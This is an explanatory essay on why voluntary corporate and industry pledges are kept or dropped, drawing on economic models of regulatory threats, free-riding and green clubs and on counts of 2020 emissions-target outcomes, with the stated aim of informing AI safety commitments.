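# Why some voluntary industry pledges are kept and others abandoned, and what this implies for AI safety commitments

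## What it means to keep a pledge, and the six features compared

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry to do something that no law requires of it at the time. Companies have pledged to cut emissions, label alcohol, raise wages, recycle batteries and fit safety equipment, often by a stated date. *Legal Accountability for Corporate Targets on Environmental and Social Impacts* (Bédat, 2025) describes such commitments as largely unenforceable. Governments have relied on them for decades in place of legislation, and assessments of the results differ. The OECD judged their environmental effectiveness often questionable in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 47 papers and concluded that such agreements can work if governments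 set them up and monitor them properly. Developers of advanced AI have made similar pledges about the safety of their systems, so the record of older industries is relevant to what we can expect from them.

Twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to virtually all new passenger vehicles by 1 September 2022, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Fifteen had fitted it to more than 95% of their vehicles by the production year that ended in August 2022, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). The other five followed within a year, according to the institute's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). By contrast, the airline Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but when 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention that target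 and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Six features might explain why some pledges end like the carmakers' and others like Finnair's: a quantified target, third-party verification, low compliance cost, market rewards, competitor coverage and a regulatory backstop. Testing these explanations requires agreeing on what counts as keeping a pledge.

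### Four outcomes

A pledge can end in four ways. The firm may follow through, meaning it does what it promised, as first worded and by the original date. It may miss the target and admit it. It may let the date pass without reporting whether it met the target, in which case the target has disappeared. Or it may replace the target with a weaker or later one.

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, applied a version of this scheme to 1,041 firms with emissions targets for 2020, using the firms' own yearly answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate data from companies. They counted a target as achieved if the firm's last report on it showed 100% progress or the status "achieved". They counted it as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short, and as disappeared if the firm's last report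 on it came before 2021 and showed it unmet. For example, a 2020 target would count as disappeared if a firm announced it in 2016, reported its progress for two years and then left it out of its answers from 2019.

These categories do not quite match the four outcomes. A "failed" firm has reported a figure below 100% to CDP but has not necessarily told the public. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the failed firms, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. The disappeared group is also mixed, so a target's disappearance suggests a miss but does not prove one. Some firms seem to have silently removed a target they were likely to miss, while others moved to a more ambitious target with a later date. On average, the disappeared firms cut emissions about as much as the firms that achieved their targets, but 63.2% of the disappeared firms with absolute emissions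 targets would have missed them, judging by the emissions they disclosed.

Finnair's target disappeared and was also replaced by new ones, so it belongs under two headings. For such cases, it helps to record separately whether the firm reported a result on the original target and whether a new target replaced it. A tougher target with a later date does not count as follow-through, because anyone who relied on the original date still has no result.

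Judging firms by the original wording of their pledges can also favour them. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) cites the power company Constellation Energy, which committed to fully carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements", so it could miss 2040 by a wide margin and still keep its promise as worded. Dates leave room for interpretation too. The last five carmakers kept the braking pledge only if "by September 1, 2022" covers the production year that began on that day, which is how the institute read it.

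### Follow-through, ambition and additional effect

Three questions about a pledge are separate: whether the firm met its target, whether the target was ambitious, and whether the pledge caused the improvement. A pledge's additional effect is the improvement that would not have happened without it.

Suppose a dairy used 100 units of energy per tonne of cheese in 2020, and its energy use per tonne falls by 2% a year as it replaces worn-out boilers. In 2024 it pledges a 15% cut from the 2020 level by 2030. It has already made a cut of nearly 8%, more than half of what it is promising. If it simply goes on replacing boilers, it reaches 81.7 units in 2030, a cut of 18.3%, and can announce that it beat its target. The pledge's additional effect is zero, because energy use would have been the same without the pledge. Now suppose a second dairy with the same history pledges a 30% cut, makes an effort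 and gets to 75 units. It misses its target by five percentage points, so a count of kept pledges ranks it below the first dairy, even though its pledge saved 6.7 units per tonne that replacing boilers alone would not have saved.

Real agreements have looked like the first dairy's. Börkey and Lévêque (1998), in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, report the criticism that the German industry agreement on greenhouse gases required energy efficiency to improve by an average of 1.2% a year from 1987 to 2005, although it had improved by 1.8% a year from 1970 to 1993. Compounded over the agreement's 18 years, the old pace would have cut energy use per unit of output by about 28%, and the agreed pace by about 20%. The agreement may still have had an effect, since the cheapest savings may have run out by then, but a target below the past trend gives no reason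 to credit the agreement with the result. Bryden and colleagues describe a British energy agreement with the chemical industry that began in 1997 but measured progress from 1990, so the companies had achieved half of the target before the agreement started.

Börkey and Lévêque distinguish the effectiveness of the negotiated target from the gap between target and result. Industry may bargain the target down, or it may accept an ambitious one and miss it. Jiang and colleagues found no association between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed.

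Additional effect is the hardest to establish because nobody observes what the firm would have done otherwise. Aldy and colleagues point out that a company's emissions can fall because it sold a division or the local electricity grid became cleaner. They also imagine two identical firms, one that pays a carbon price and one that pays none but has a voluntary target it values at the same amount per tonne. Both end up with the same emissions. An analyst who compares them knowing about only the price or only the target will conclude that whichever one the analyst knows about does nothing.

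### Types of pledge

Voluntary pledges differ in who sets the terms. In a unilateral pledge, a single firm chooses its own target and how to report on it. In an industry code, a group of firms adopts common rules, usually through a trade association. Börkey and Lévêque class both as unilateral commitments because no public authority takes part, but a code, unlike a single firm's pledge, allows free-riding. If the industry's reputation improves or a threatened law becomes less likely, every member benefits, including those that did nothing. Most codes do little to prevent this. In Börkey and Lévêque's survey, typical codes set qualitative aims and make no provision for monitoring or sanctions.

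A negotiated agreement is a deal between industry and a government, which usually undertakes not to introduce a new law or tax as long as industry meets the target. In the German version, the whole sector is responsible for meeting the target. Firms are still tempted to free-ride, because a new law would apply equally to those that made an effort and those that didn't. In the Dutch version, each firm signs its own contract, and the authority that licenses its plants can tighten the licence if the firm's plan is inadequate. In a seven-country sample that Börkey and Lévêque reproduce, 90% of Dutch agreements were legally binding, compared with 2% of German ones. Even a binding agreement starts as a pledge, because no law obliged the firm to sign. Governments also run voluntary schemes whose terms they write themselves, such as the European Union's environmental management and audit scheme.

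Free-riding here is more a prediction than a finding. Börkey and Lévêque say the little evidence they had did not support it. German industry, under collective responsibility, exceeded its targets for phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, substitutes cost the same and consumers were pressing for the change, so companies had little to gain by holding back.

### Scoring the six features

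The table gives a test for each feature. "Present" always means that the condition that should favour follow-through holds, so a pledge with low compliance costs is marked "present" on compliance cost.

| Feature | Question | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified target | Is there a number, a baseline and a date? | All three | One or two, or all three with an escape clause | None |
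| Third-party verification | Does someone outside the firm's control check the result? | An outsider checks every firm's result and publishes the finding | An outsider checks only procedures or only some firms, or keeps the finding private | Firms report on themselves, or nobody reports |
| Low compliance cost | What does keeping the pledge cost, counting delay and lost sales? | Very little, or an outlay that pays for itself within a few years | A noticeable expense that leaves products and launch dates alone | Lost sales, delayed products or major new investment |
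| Market reward | Who buys, lends or joins the firm on better terms because it kept the pledge? | Identifiable customers, lenders or recruits who can tell a kept pledge from a broken one | A reward for making the pledge, whatever happens afterwards | Nobody |
| Competitor coverage | What share of the market does the same pledge bind? | 90% or more | 50% to 90% | Under 50% |
| Regulatory backstop | Which law binds the firm if the pledge fails? | A law in force, or a specific one that the government is ready to apply | A general threat with no text or date, or one from a reluctant government | None |

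A quantified target lets observers tell success from failure. Negotiators can skew the baseline more easily than any other part of the target. Bryden and colleagues describe a Canadian agreement on vehicle emissions in which the parties measured the cut against an estimate of future performance. On some readings, the industry could have met the target without any new measures. If the target is a level to reach, such as 95% of cars, the baseline is the level on the day of the promise.

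The strength of third-party verification depends on what the outsiders check and how competent they are. Under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, teams that included people from outside the industry assessed Canadian plants from 1993. They checked whether the plants followed the codes of practice but not their emissions, so the verification scores as partial. In a German agreement on scrapped cars, some of the independent experts who certified dismantling firms were poorly qualified, and many certified firms fell short of the standard.

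Pledges that look similar can have very different compliance costs. Bryden and colleagues give about £1,000 per product for putting health information on alcohol labels, and about £275 million over six years for an Italian oil company that agreed to improve its petrol. A low cost does not guarantee compliance. The British labelling agreement reached 15% compliance against a target of 50%, mainly because some large producers never joined.

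Market reward is a weaker incentive to keep a pledge than it may seem, because firms often receive it when they announce the pledge. Jiang and colleagues found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after firms announced 2020 targets, and they detected no significant penalty on either when firms missed them. That counts as partial market reward at best. Investors may even dislike such pledges. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response, and that the firms with the worse reactions later cut emissions more. One possible explanation is that investors can tell which pledges will cost money. The same team's earlier study of 2020 targets found no significant price reaction to announcements, though it could test only 90 firms.

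Competitor coverage should be measured as a share of sales, output or pollution, because a count of firms can be misleading. A Belgian battery-recycling agreement covered 95% to 98% of the batteries sold there, while the Italian petrol agreement covered one company with 30% of the market. The cut-offs in the table are conventions, but the lower one has a precedent. The Dutch government was unwilling to sign a chemicals agreement that covered less than half of the industry.

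The difficulty with a regulatory backstop is credibility. British firms that broke their energy agreements lost an 80% rebate on the Climate Change Levy, a tax on industrial energy use, for at least two years. The tax already existed, so firms didn't have to guess whether the government would impose it. Germany threatened legislation in its greenhouse-gas agreement, but Börkey and Lévêque suggest that industry had less reason to believe the threat because the government was worried about German firms' competitiveness after reunification.

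The German case also shows how hindsight can bias the scores. Someone who knows that a pledge achieved little will tend to judge the threat behind it as weak. The scores are more reliable if the assessor bases them on the text of the pledge and the state of the law on the day it was made, before looking up the outcome. A law that a government passes later because the pledge failed does not count as a backstop unless firms had reason to expect it.

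### Why features of kept pledges need not be causes

Suppose that most of the kept pledges in a collection have numbers, auditors and a law in the background, and most of the broken ones do not. This pattern would not show that adding these features to a new pledge will make firms keep it, because several other explanations also fit.

One is the selection effect, the distortion that arises when the firms that join were already going to improve. In 1999 the mayor of Tucson, Arizona, invited local businesses to pledge to pay a living wage. Of 18,632 eligible businesses, 111 joined, and 99.4% of their employees already earned that much, while 40% of all jobs in the city paid less. Comparing members with non-members would have made the programme look very successful. Aldy and colleagues describe the same weakness at several stages of emissions data. The firm decides whether to have a target,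 CDP decides whether to survey the firm, and the firm then decides whether to answer and whether to let CDP publish the answers. Selection can also favour firms with worse records. In a Mexican programme that gave members a two-year reprieve from penalties, firms with a recent fine were three times as likely to join as firms without one.

A pledge can also have one of these features because the firms already expect to keep it. The British chemical association that had already achieved half of its energy target was keen to have well-specified targets in the agreement, for credibility with outsiders. A firm that knows it will succeed risks little by accepting a precise target, while one that expects to fail has reason to prefer vague wording and no auditor.

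A single cause may also produce several features at once. Responsible Care began in Canada after a series of major chemical accidents, when companies faced boycotts, local opposition and the prospect of new laws. The Canadian programme acquired relatively ambitious codes, outside assessors and the threat of expulsion. When France adopted the programme in 1990, there had been no recent major accident and no new law was in prospect. The French codes were recommendations, and companies reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque expected little from the French programme and attribute the difference to outside pressure. Their explanation is plausible, but the two programmes differ in pressure, ambition and verification together, so the comparison cannot show whether outside assessors would have changed anything in France.

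More cases help only if the features vary independently. Six features with three levels each allow 729 combinations, but Bryden and colleagues reviewed papers covering only 36 agreements. They add that researchers may have chosen to evaluate agreements that went unusually well or badly, which would make the contrast between kept and broken pledges look sharper than it is.

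## Economic models of when firms keep voluntary pledges

Economic models assume that a firm wants profit and work out when keeping a costly promise would be profitable. They are useful because comparing kept and broken pledges cannot by itself show what made firms keep them. The models fall into two groups, depending on whether firms make pledges to avoid a law or to earn a reputation.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

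The best-known model of a legislative threat comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm an agreement to cut its pollution by a certain amount. If the firm refuses, the legislature passes a law requiring a cut with probability p. The firm accepts if the agreement costs it no more than the expected cost of the law:

cost of the agreed cut ≤ p × cost of complying with the law

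Suppose a cut of *a* units costs the firm *a*² thousand dollars, and the law would require a cut of 10 units, at a cost of $100,000. If the law has an 81% chance of passing, its expected cost is $81,000, and the firm will agree to cut up to 9 units to avoid the law. At 25% it will agree to at most 5 units, and at 4% to only 2. When the law is unlikely to pass, the firm may therefore keep its pledge fully and still improve very little.

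The regulator still has reason to accept the weak pledge. A 25% chance of a 10-unit cut averages 2.5 units, so any agreement between 2.5 and 5 units brings a larger average cut at no greater expected cost to the firm. A companion paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, shows that with a single firm a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that the agreed cut is generally larger when the law is more likely to pass. If the law is likely enough, the cut can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. Agreements can also be cheaper than laws because they let firms choose their own methods. If that flexibility saved the firm in the example a fifth of its costs and the law was certain to pass, the firm would agree to cut about 11 units, more than the 10 the law would require.

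In reality, lobbying can change p, the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models p as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and an environmental group. In this model, an agreement still emerges that improves welfare and is more efficient than the legal quota. But a firm can also lobby to make its pledge cheaper. If the firm in the example lobbied to reduce p from 81% to 25%, the largest cut it would accept would fall from 9 units to 5.

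### Forestalling a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that cut pollution without negotiating with anyone. Citizens who want regulation must first bear the cost of a political campaign. Firms can prevent the campaign by cutting pollution until the remaining benefit of a law is less than the campaign would cost. If a law would be worth $50 million to citizens and a campaign would cost them $30 million, the firms need to provide improvements worth slightly more than $20 million, and they have no reason to provide more. When campaigning becomes cheaper, the firms have to do more to prevent it.

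Maxwell and colleagues tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. Higher membership led firms to reduce their releases. This fits the model, but people who join conservation groups may also choose cleaner products and complain to local factories, so the threat of regulation may not explain the whole effect.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, argue that a threat of regulation need not be strong and credible to move an industry. They model uncertainty about whether an advocacy group will trigger legislative action and about whether a bill will then pass. More uncertainty of either kind can reduce or increase voluntary action, so firms might respond to a vague threat more than its vagueness would suggest.

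### Free-riding in industry agreements

Firms are tempted to free-ride when a threatened law would apply to a whole industry, and Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) asked whether an agreement can survive free-riding and illustrated the answer with an example of two identical firms.

Each of the two firms emits 10 units and earns $100. Cutting emissions by *x* units costs a firm *x*² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if the firms do not manage this voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units, pay $32 in tax on the other 8 and keep $64. If both firms took part voluntarily, each would cut 2 units and keep $96. But if only one took part, it would have to cut all 4 units and would keep $84, while the other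 firm did nothing and kept $100.

Once one firm has agreed to take part, the other does better by staying out. The remaining participant would still rather earn $84 than trigger the tax and earn $64, so it makes the entire cut itself. The agreement meets the target, but abatement costs $16 in total instead of $8 under the tax, because one large cut is more expensive than two small ones.

The same reasoning applies to larger industries. Dawson and Segerson show that firms meet the target voluntarily only if the number of participants is the smallest at which each earns more by taking part than by paying the tax. With twenty firms of this kind, a target of 160 units and the same $4 tax, that number is seven. Each participant cuts about 5.7 units and earns about $67, while the other thirteen firms cut nothing and earn $100 each. If one of the seven left, the other six would earn about $56 each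 by continuing, less than the $64 they would earn under the tax. They would stop participating too, so each of the seven has a reason to stay.

This result is more hopeful than the usual account of free-riding, but it relies on strong assumptions. The tax must follow automatically if the industry misses its target, and each participant must know that its own departure would cause the miss. Even then, the firms may not take part. If the target for the two firms were 12 units, a lone participant would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it would also be stable for neither to take part. Dawson and Segerson also assume that abatement has little effect on competition in the product market, since it usually makes up a small share of production costs. That assumption is less plausible for a pledge that requires a firm to delay or withdraw a product while its rivals keep selling theirs.

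Some evidence fits the pattern they predict. Börkey and Lévêque had found little sign of free-riding, but Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey in which small and medium-sized firms tended to free-ride on agreements that trade associations had made for them. The agency thought this free-riding might have little effect on the environmental result but could make the agreements unstable.

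### Pledges as clubs

Some firms make pledges when no law is expected. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) explains this with the economic theory of clubs. Customers, lenders and neighbours might reward a cleaner firm, but they often cannot observe which firms are cleaner, and any firm can claim to be. A voluntary programme gives its members a shared name that outsiders recognise. Like the benefits of a golf club, the name is available only to members, and one member's use of it does not leave less for the others. In return, members' main obligation is to meet the programme's standards.

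Potoski and Prakash's earlier study, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, argues that by joining a programme, a firm gains the benefit of its name, which it would not get by taking the same measures alone. Joining can be expensive. Setting up the management system that the international standard ISO 14001 requires, and having an outsider audit it, initially cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

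Prakash and Potoski point out in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that joining a club and complying with its standards are separate decisions. Once a firm can use the club's name, it can save money by ignoring the standards. If enough members do this, outsiders stop trusting the name, and the members that complied lose their reward too. A shared reputation is therefore valuable only if the club catches members that shirk. Potoski and Prakash list three tools for this: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

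*Regulation by Reputation*, which examines similar clubs for non-profit organisations, notes that monitoring and sanctions make membership more expensive. Adopting them may therefore drive away potential members, but a club without them attracts firms that want to use its name without doing what it requires. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a review of the rules of more than 400 programmes, found that many have weaknesses in monitoring and enforcement that let members shirk. Because the review assessed rules, it does not show how many members shirked.

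The size of the club also matters. More members make its name better known, but if every firm belongs, membership no longer distinguishes the better ones. In *Green Clubs*, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) build a formal model in which crowding favours small clubs, but small clubs do nothing to prevent free-riding on the cleaner environment that members produce.

A club can also fail because outsiders do not reward its members. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors may punish a chemical company for staying out of a programme without rewarding those that join. Consumers may leave it to others to pay more for cleaner goods. Programmes succeed more easily when buyers also benefit directly, for example through lower electricity bills from efficient appliances. Outsiders also have reason to worry that a programme will build a reputation on strict standards and then quietly relax them. Making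 the rules hard to change helps guard against this. The organisation behind ISO 14001, for example, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that took part in drafting a standard and three-quarters of all voting members.

### A condition for keeping a pledge

The following condition is this reference's own simplified summary of these models. A firm keeps its pledge if

**C ≤ M + d·S + q·R**

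C is the cost of compliance, and M is the market reward the firm gets only if it keeps the pledge. The chance that someone detects a breach is d, and S is what the firm then loses through fines, expulsion or a damaged reputation. A breach raises the chance of regulation by q, and R is what that regulation would cost the firm.

M excludes the rewards firms receive for announcing a pledge. These may be much of what firms gain, as with the 2020 emissions targets.

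Suppose a company is the only producer of a chemical and has pledged to install filters that cost $10 million. Keeping the pledge would bring in $2 million in extra sales. Breaking it would have a 50% chance of being discovered, which would cost the company $4 million in lost contracts. A breach would also raise the chance of a law that would cost the company $30 million by 30 percentage points. Now suppose twenty such companies have each made the same pledge, and each company's breach raises the chance of the law by only 1.5 points.

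| $ million | Sole producer | One of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost, C | 10 | 10 |
| Market reward, M | 2 | 2 |
| Expected loss from detection, d·S | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Expected cost of added regulation, q·R | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.015 × 30 = 0.45 |
| M + d·S + q·R | 13 | 4.45 |
| Decision | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it |

Each of the twenty companies saves $5.55 million by breaking its pledge, whatever the others do. But if all twenty break their pledges, the chance of the law rises by 30 percentage points, and each company expects to lose $9 million from regulation and $2 million from detection, a total of $11 million. Keeping their pledges would have cost each company $10 million, less $2 million in extra sales, for a net cost of $8 million, so each is $3 million worse off than if all had kept them. The industry in Dawson and Segerson's model avoids this outcome because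 each participant's departure triggers the tax, which makes q equal to 1 for every participant.

The condition assumes that firms calculate whether to breach a pledge, but some breaches don't result from such a calculation. Potoski and Prakash note that firms, especially small ones, may lack the staff or knowledge to meet a programme's standards. Penalties do little to make such firms comply, but training might help. Other researchers think that firms in an industry can hold each other to shared norms without formal penalties. Disapproval from peers would count as part of S in the condition, but it is hard to quantify in advance.

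### Why adding up features misleads

The condition multiplies the probability of detection, d, by the loss that detection brings, S. If S is zero, d·S is zero however good the auditor is, so verification without a sanction gives the firm no additional reason to keep its pledge. An audit report could prompt customers to leave or legislators to act, and the resulting loss to the firm would then count as the sanction.

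The group of twenty companies is a less extreme example. Perfect auditing would raise d from 0.5 to 1 and the right-hand side from $4.45 million to $6.45 million, still less than the $10 million cost. Raising the loss a company suffers when detected to $10 million, without changing the auditing, would give $7.45 million, which is also too little. Doing both would give $12.45 million, enough for the companies to keep their pledges.

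A quantified target also affects d, the probability that a breach is detected. If a firm pledges only to "take safety seriously", even a diligent auditor cannot establish a breach, so d is close to zero. Regulation depends on detection too, because a government is unlikely to respond to a breach it never hears about.

A checklist that awards one point per feature misses these incentives. A pledge with a numerical target, an outside auditor and every competitor on board would score three out of six, yet a firm that lost nothing by breaking it would have no financial reason to keep it. The sole producer's pledge could score only one point, for its regulatory backstop, and still survive. None of the six features is itself a sanction. The loss has to come from customers, other members of a programme or the state, so judging an auditor's usefulness requires knowing what happens to a firm after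 a bad report.

The models differ on which features matter, partly because each omits some features. The table lists their predictions, some of which are inferences from how the models work.

| Feature | Segerson and Miceli | Maxwell and colleagues | Dawson and Segerson | Potoski and Prakash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantified target | Defines the bargain | Unnecessary; actual cuts count | Essential, for the industry as a whole | Clear standards make the name worth more |
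| Third-party verification | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled; the regulator knows the total | Important, together with sanctions |
| Low compliance cost | Firm accepts a larger cut | Forestalling a law is cheaper | Matters relative to the cost of the tax | Attracts members, but an easy standard proves little |
| Market reward | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Assumed to be absent | Main reason to join |
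| Competitor coverage | Free-riding makes agreement less likely | Firms acting separately do too little | Partial coverage can meet the target; full coverage is usually unstable | Helps until membership distinguishes nobody |
| Regulatory backstop | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive, and must cover the whole industry | Helpful but not required |

### Withdrawing the threat, and the regulator's own promise

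A government may drop its proposed law once an industry has signed a pledge. In the threat-based models, this removes the reason to comply. For the sole producer, q·R falls from $9 million to zero, which lowers the right-hand side to $4 million, so the firm breaks the pledge. In Dawson and Segerson's two-firm example, a participant would earn $84 by continuing and $100 by stopping. The firms that Maxwell and colleagues describe would need to do only enough to deter a new campaign. Club members would keep complying as long as outsiders still rewarded them and the club still caught shirkers.

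Whether a firm keeps a pledge also depends on when it spends the money. If the sole producer had already spent $7 million on its filters when the threat disappeared, it would compare only the remaining $3 million with the $4 million, and finish the job. A pledge that requires a single early investment is therefore more likely to be kept than one that costs money every year, because with annual costs the firm must repeatedly decide whether to keep paying.

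As well as keeping the threat of legislation in place, regulators must convince firms that they will not impose new rules as long as the firms comply, as Delmas and Terlaak (2002) argue in *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements*. Firms may alter their equipment and management to suit an agreement, and they lose that investment if the government later changes the rules. The condition gives the same result, since q is the amount by which a breach raises the probability of legislation. The sole producer's q of 30 points could reflect a 40% chance of a law after a breach and a 10% chance otherwise. If the government is 40% likely to legislate whatever the company does, q is zero and the pledge fails, just as it would if the government were certain never to legislate.

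The two promises require a government that can act on its word. Delmas and Terlaak argue that negotiated agreements need a government with few constraints from other bodies, because a regulator that has many of them to satisfy can neither guarantee that the rules will stay the same nor be sure of carrying out its threat. For regulation, by contrast, earlier research had found that governments are more credible when courts, legislatures and regional authorities constrain them. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency shares its responsibilities with four government departments, and several committees in each house of Congress deal with the environment. The country had about 40 voluntary agreements, none of which explicitly replaced regulation for an entire industry, while the Netherlands had concluded more than 100 negotiated agreements. In return for industry's greenhouse-gas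 agreement, the German government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax.

Four countries are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Delmas and Terlaak mention that American firms are unusually individualistic, which would also make collective agreements rare. They compare which agreements governments manage to conclude, so their study is better evidence about why firms sign than about whether they comply.

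## Counts of how large sets of pledges turned out

The models predict that firms will break burdensome pledges when doing so has few consequences for them. To find out how often this happens, researchers have counted the outcomes of large sets of pledges. Climate targets suit this method best because hundreds of firms set targets for the same year and reported on them in the same format.

### Emissions targets for 2020

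To study the targets that firms and investors would care about most, Jiang and colleagues kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a firm's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. Scope 1 means direct emissions from things the firm owns or controls, such as furnaces and lorries, and Scope 2 means emissions from generating the electricity and heat it buys. They also left out firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether. The remaining 1,041 firms produced 2.5 billion tons of direct emissions in 2020, about 5% of the world total, and had promised cuts averaging 24%.

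Of these firms, 633 reported meeting their targets and 88 reported falling short. The targets of the other 320 disappeared, so the success rate depends on how one counts those firms.

| Treatment of disappeared targets | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 ÷ 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as missed | 633 ÷ 1,041 | 61% |
| Assume 63.2% of them missed | (633 + 118) ÷ 1,041 | 72% |

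The 88% is too high, because firms that were behind schedule were more likely to stop reporting. The 61% is probably too low, since some of the firms that stopped reporting will have met their targets. The 72% applies the miss rate that Jiang and colleagues calculated for absolute targets that disappeared. Absolute targets limit a firm's total emissions, but other firms had intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or sales. A growing firm can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise, so the miss rate for those targets may have been lower.

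All three figures rely on what firms reported about themselves. Classifying each firm as a whole also hides some disappearances, because some firms had more than one target. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023) counted 1,541 targets among the 1,041 firms in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier draft of the same study. A firm that met one target and stopped reporting another counts as a success, while a firm that missed one target counts as a failure even if it met the rest. The firms in the sample also had higher market values and better environmental records than other firms that answer CDP's questionnaire, so a wider sample might have done worse.

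Only 15% of the firms whose targets disappeared dropped them in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of the disappearances. The pandemic may have helped some firms meet their targets by reducing their activity that year.

### Sectors and ambition

Success was most common in sectors that emit relatively little. The percentages below come from the number of firms that Jiang and colleagues report for each outcome.

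| Sector | Firms | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 59 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Financials | 127 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Real estate | 51 | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| Information technology | 102 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Communication services | 52 | 63% | 2% | 35% |
| Utilities | 51 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| Industrials | 202 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| Consumer staples | 118 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
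| Consumer discretionary | 130 | 56% | 12% | 32% |
| Energy | 28 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Materials | 121 | 51% | 14% | 35% |

This pattern fits the idea that companies are more likely to keep pledges when compliance costs less, since a bank can cut its emissions more easily than a cement works. The table also shows why it matters to count targets that disappeared. Only 4% of utilities reported a failure, and earlier research had found few of their targets behind schedule, but more than a third of utilities stopped reporting.

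Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed, although one might expect ambitious targets to fail more often if cost matters. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) describes two studies that point the opposite way. Ioannou and colleagues found in 2016 that firms with harder targets completed a larger percentage of them, and Dahlmann and colleagues found in 2019 that more ambitious targets went with larger emissions cuts.

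These findings are compatible with the sector results because firms choose their own targets. A firm that already plans to replace its coal boilers can promise a large cut at little extra cost, while one with no such plans will probably promise less. So the findings don't show that a firm would do equally well if someone else set it a harder target.

### Publicity and penalties

In countries above the median for press freedom, 65% of firms met their targets, compared with 54% elsewhere. Wealth doesn't seem to account for this difference, since the rates were similar in developed (61%) and developing (58%) economies. Firms that had received more news coverage about greenhouse gases also did slightly better, at 64% compared with 58%.

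But journalists rarely reported how the targets ended. They covered 48 of the 633 successes, 3 of the 88 failures and none of the targets that disappeared. Twelve firms issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets.

The three companies whose failures reached the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx put the missed target in the headline, and over the surrounding 12 trading days the two companies' shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected. Both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news could have moved the shares, and two companies are too few to prove much. But if the coverage did hurt the shares, the loss from a detected breach, S, can be large, and firms escape it because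 the chance of detection, d, is so small. Firms can keep d small by not reporting their failures, so the penalty falls on the most candid ones.

Across the whole sample, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in media sentiment, environmental ratings, share prices or shareholder proposals after firms missed their targets. They checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, and whether people had excused firms because of the pandemic or an ambitious target, but neither explained the result. But the rating agency MSCI did give lower environmental scores to firms that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures to study, Jiang and colleagues could also have overlooked a small penalty.

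The rewards for announcing a target were modest. According to the 2023 draft, firms' media sentiment scores rose by 1.3% after they set targets, and their environmental scores from two rating agencies rose by 2.1% and 3.9%. Jiang and colleagues also found that firms that began setting targets later had worse environmental records. They suggest these firms had noticed that nobody was holding the earlier ones to account. Another possible explanation is that the most committed firms set their targets first.

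### Lower success where disclosure is mandatory

Firms were less likely to achieve their targets in countries that required environmental disclosure, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. This seems to contradict the view that regulation helps firms keep their pledges.

| Environmental disclosure | Firms | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 750 | 56.7% | 9.2% | 34.1% |
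| Not mandatory | 291 | 71.5% | 6.5% | 22.0% |

Success was also lower in countries that put a price on carbon, again because of disappearances.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. Firms in these countries may face more pressure to meet their targets, so that dropping a target quietly harms them less than missing it openly. They compare this to companies that leave a stock market to avoid its regulators. Alternatively, firms elsewhere may exaggerate their success because they don't have to publish the data that would expose them. In that case, the true gap between the two groups is smaller than it looks, or doesn't exist.

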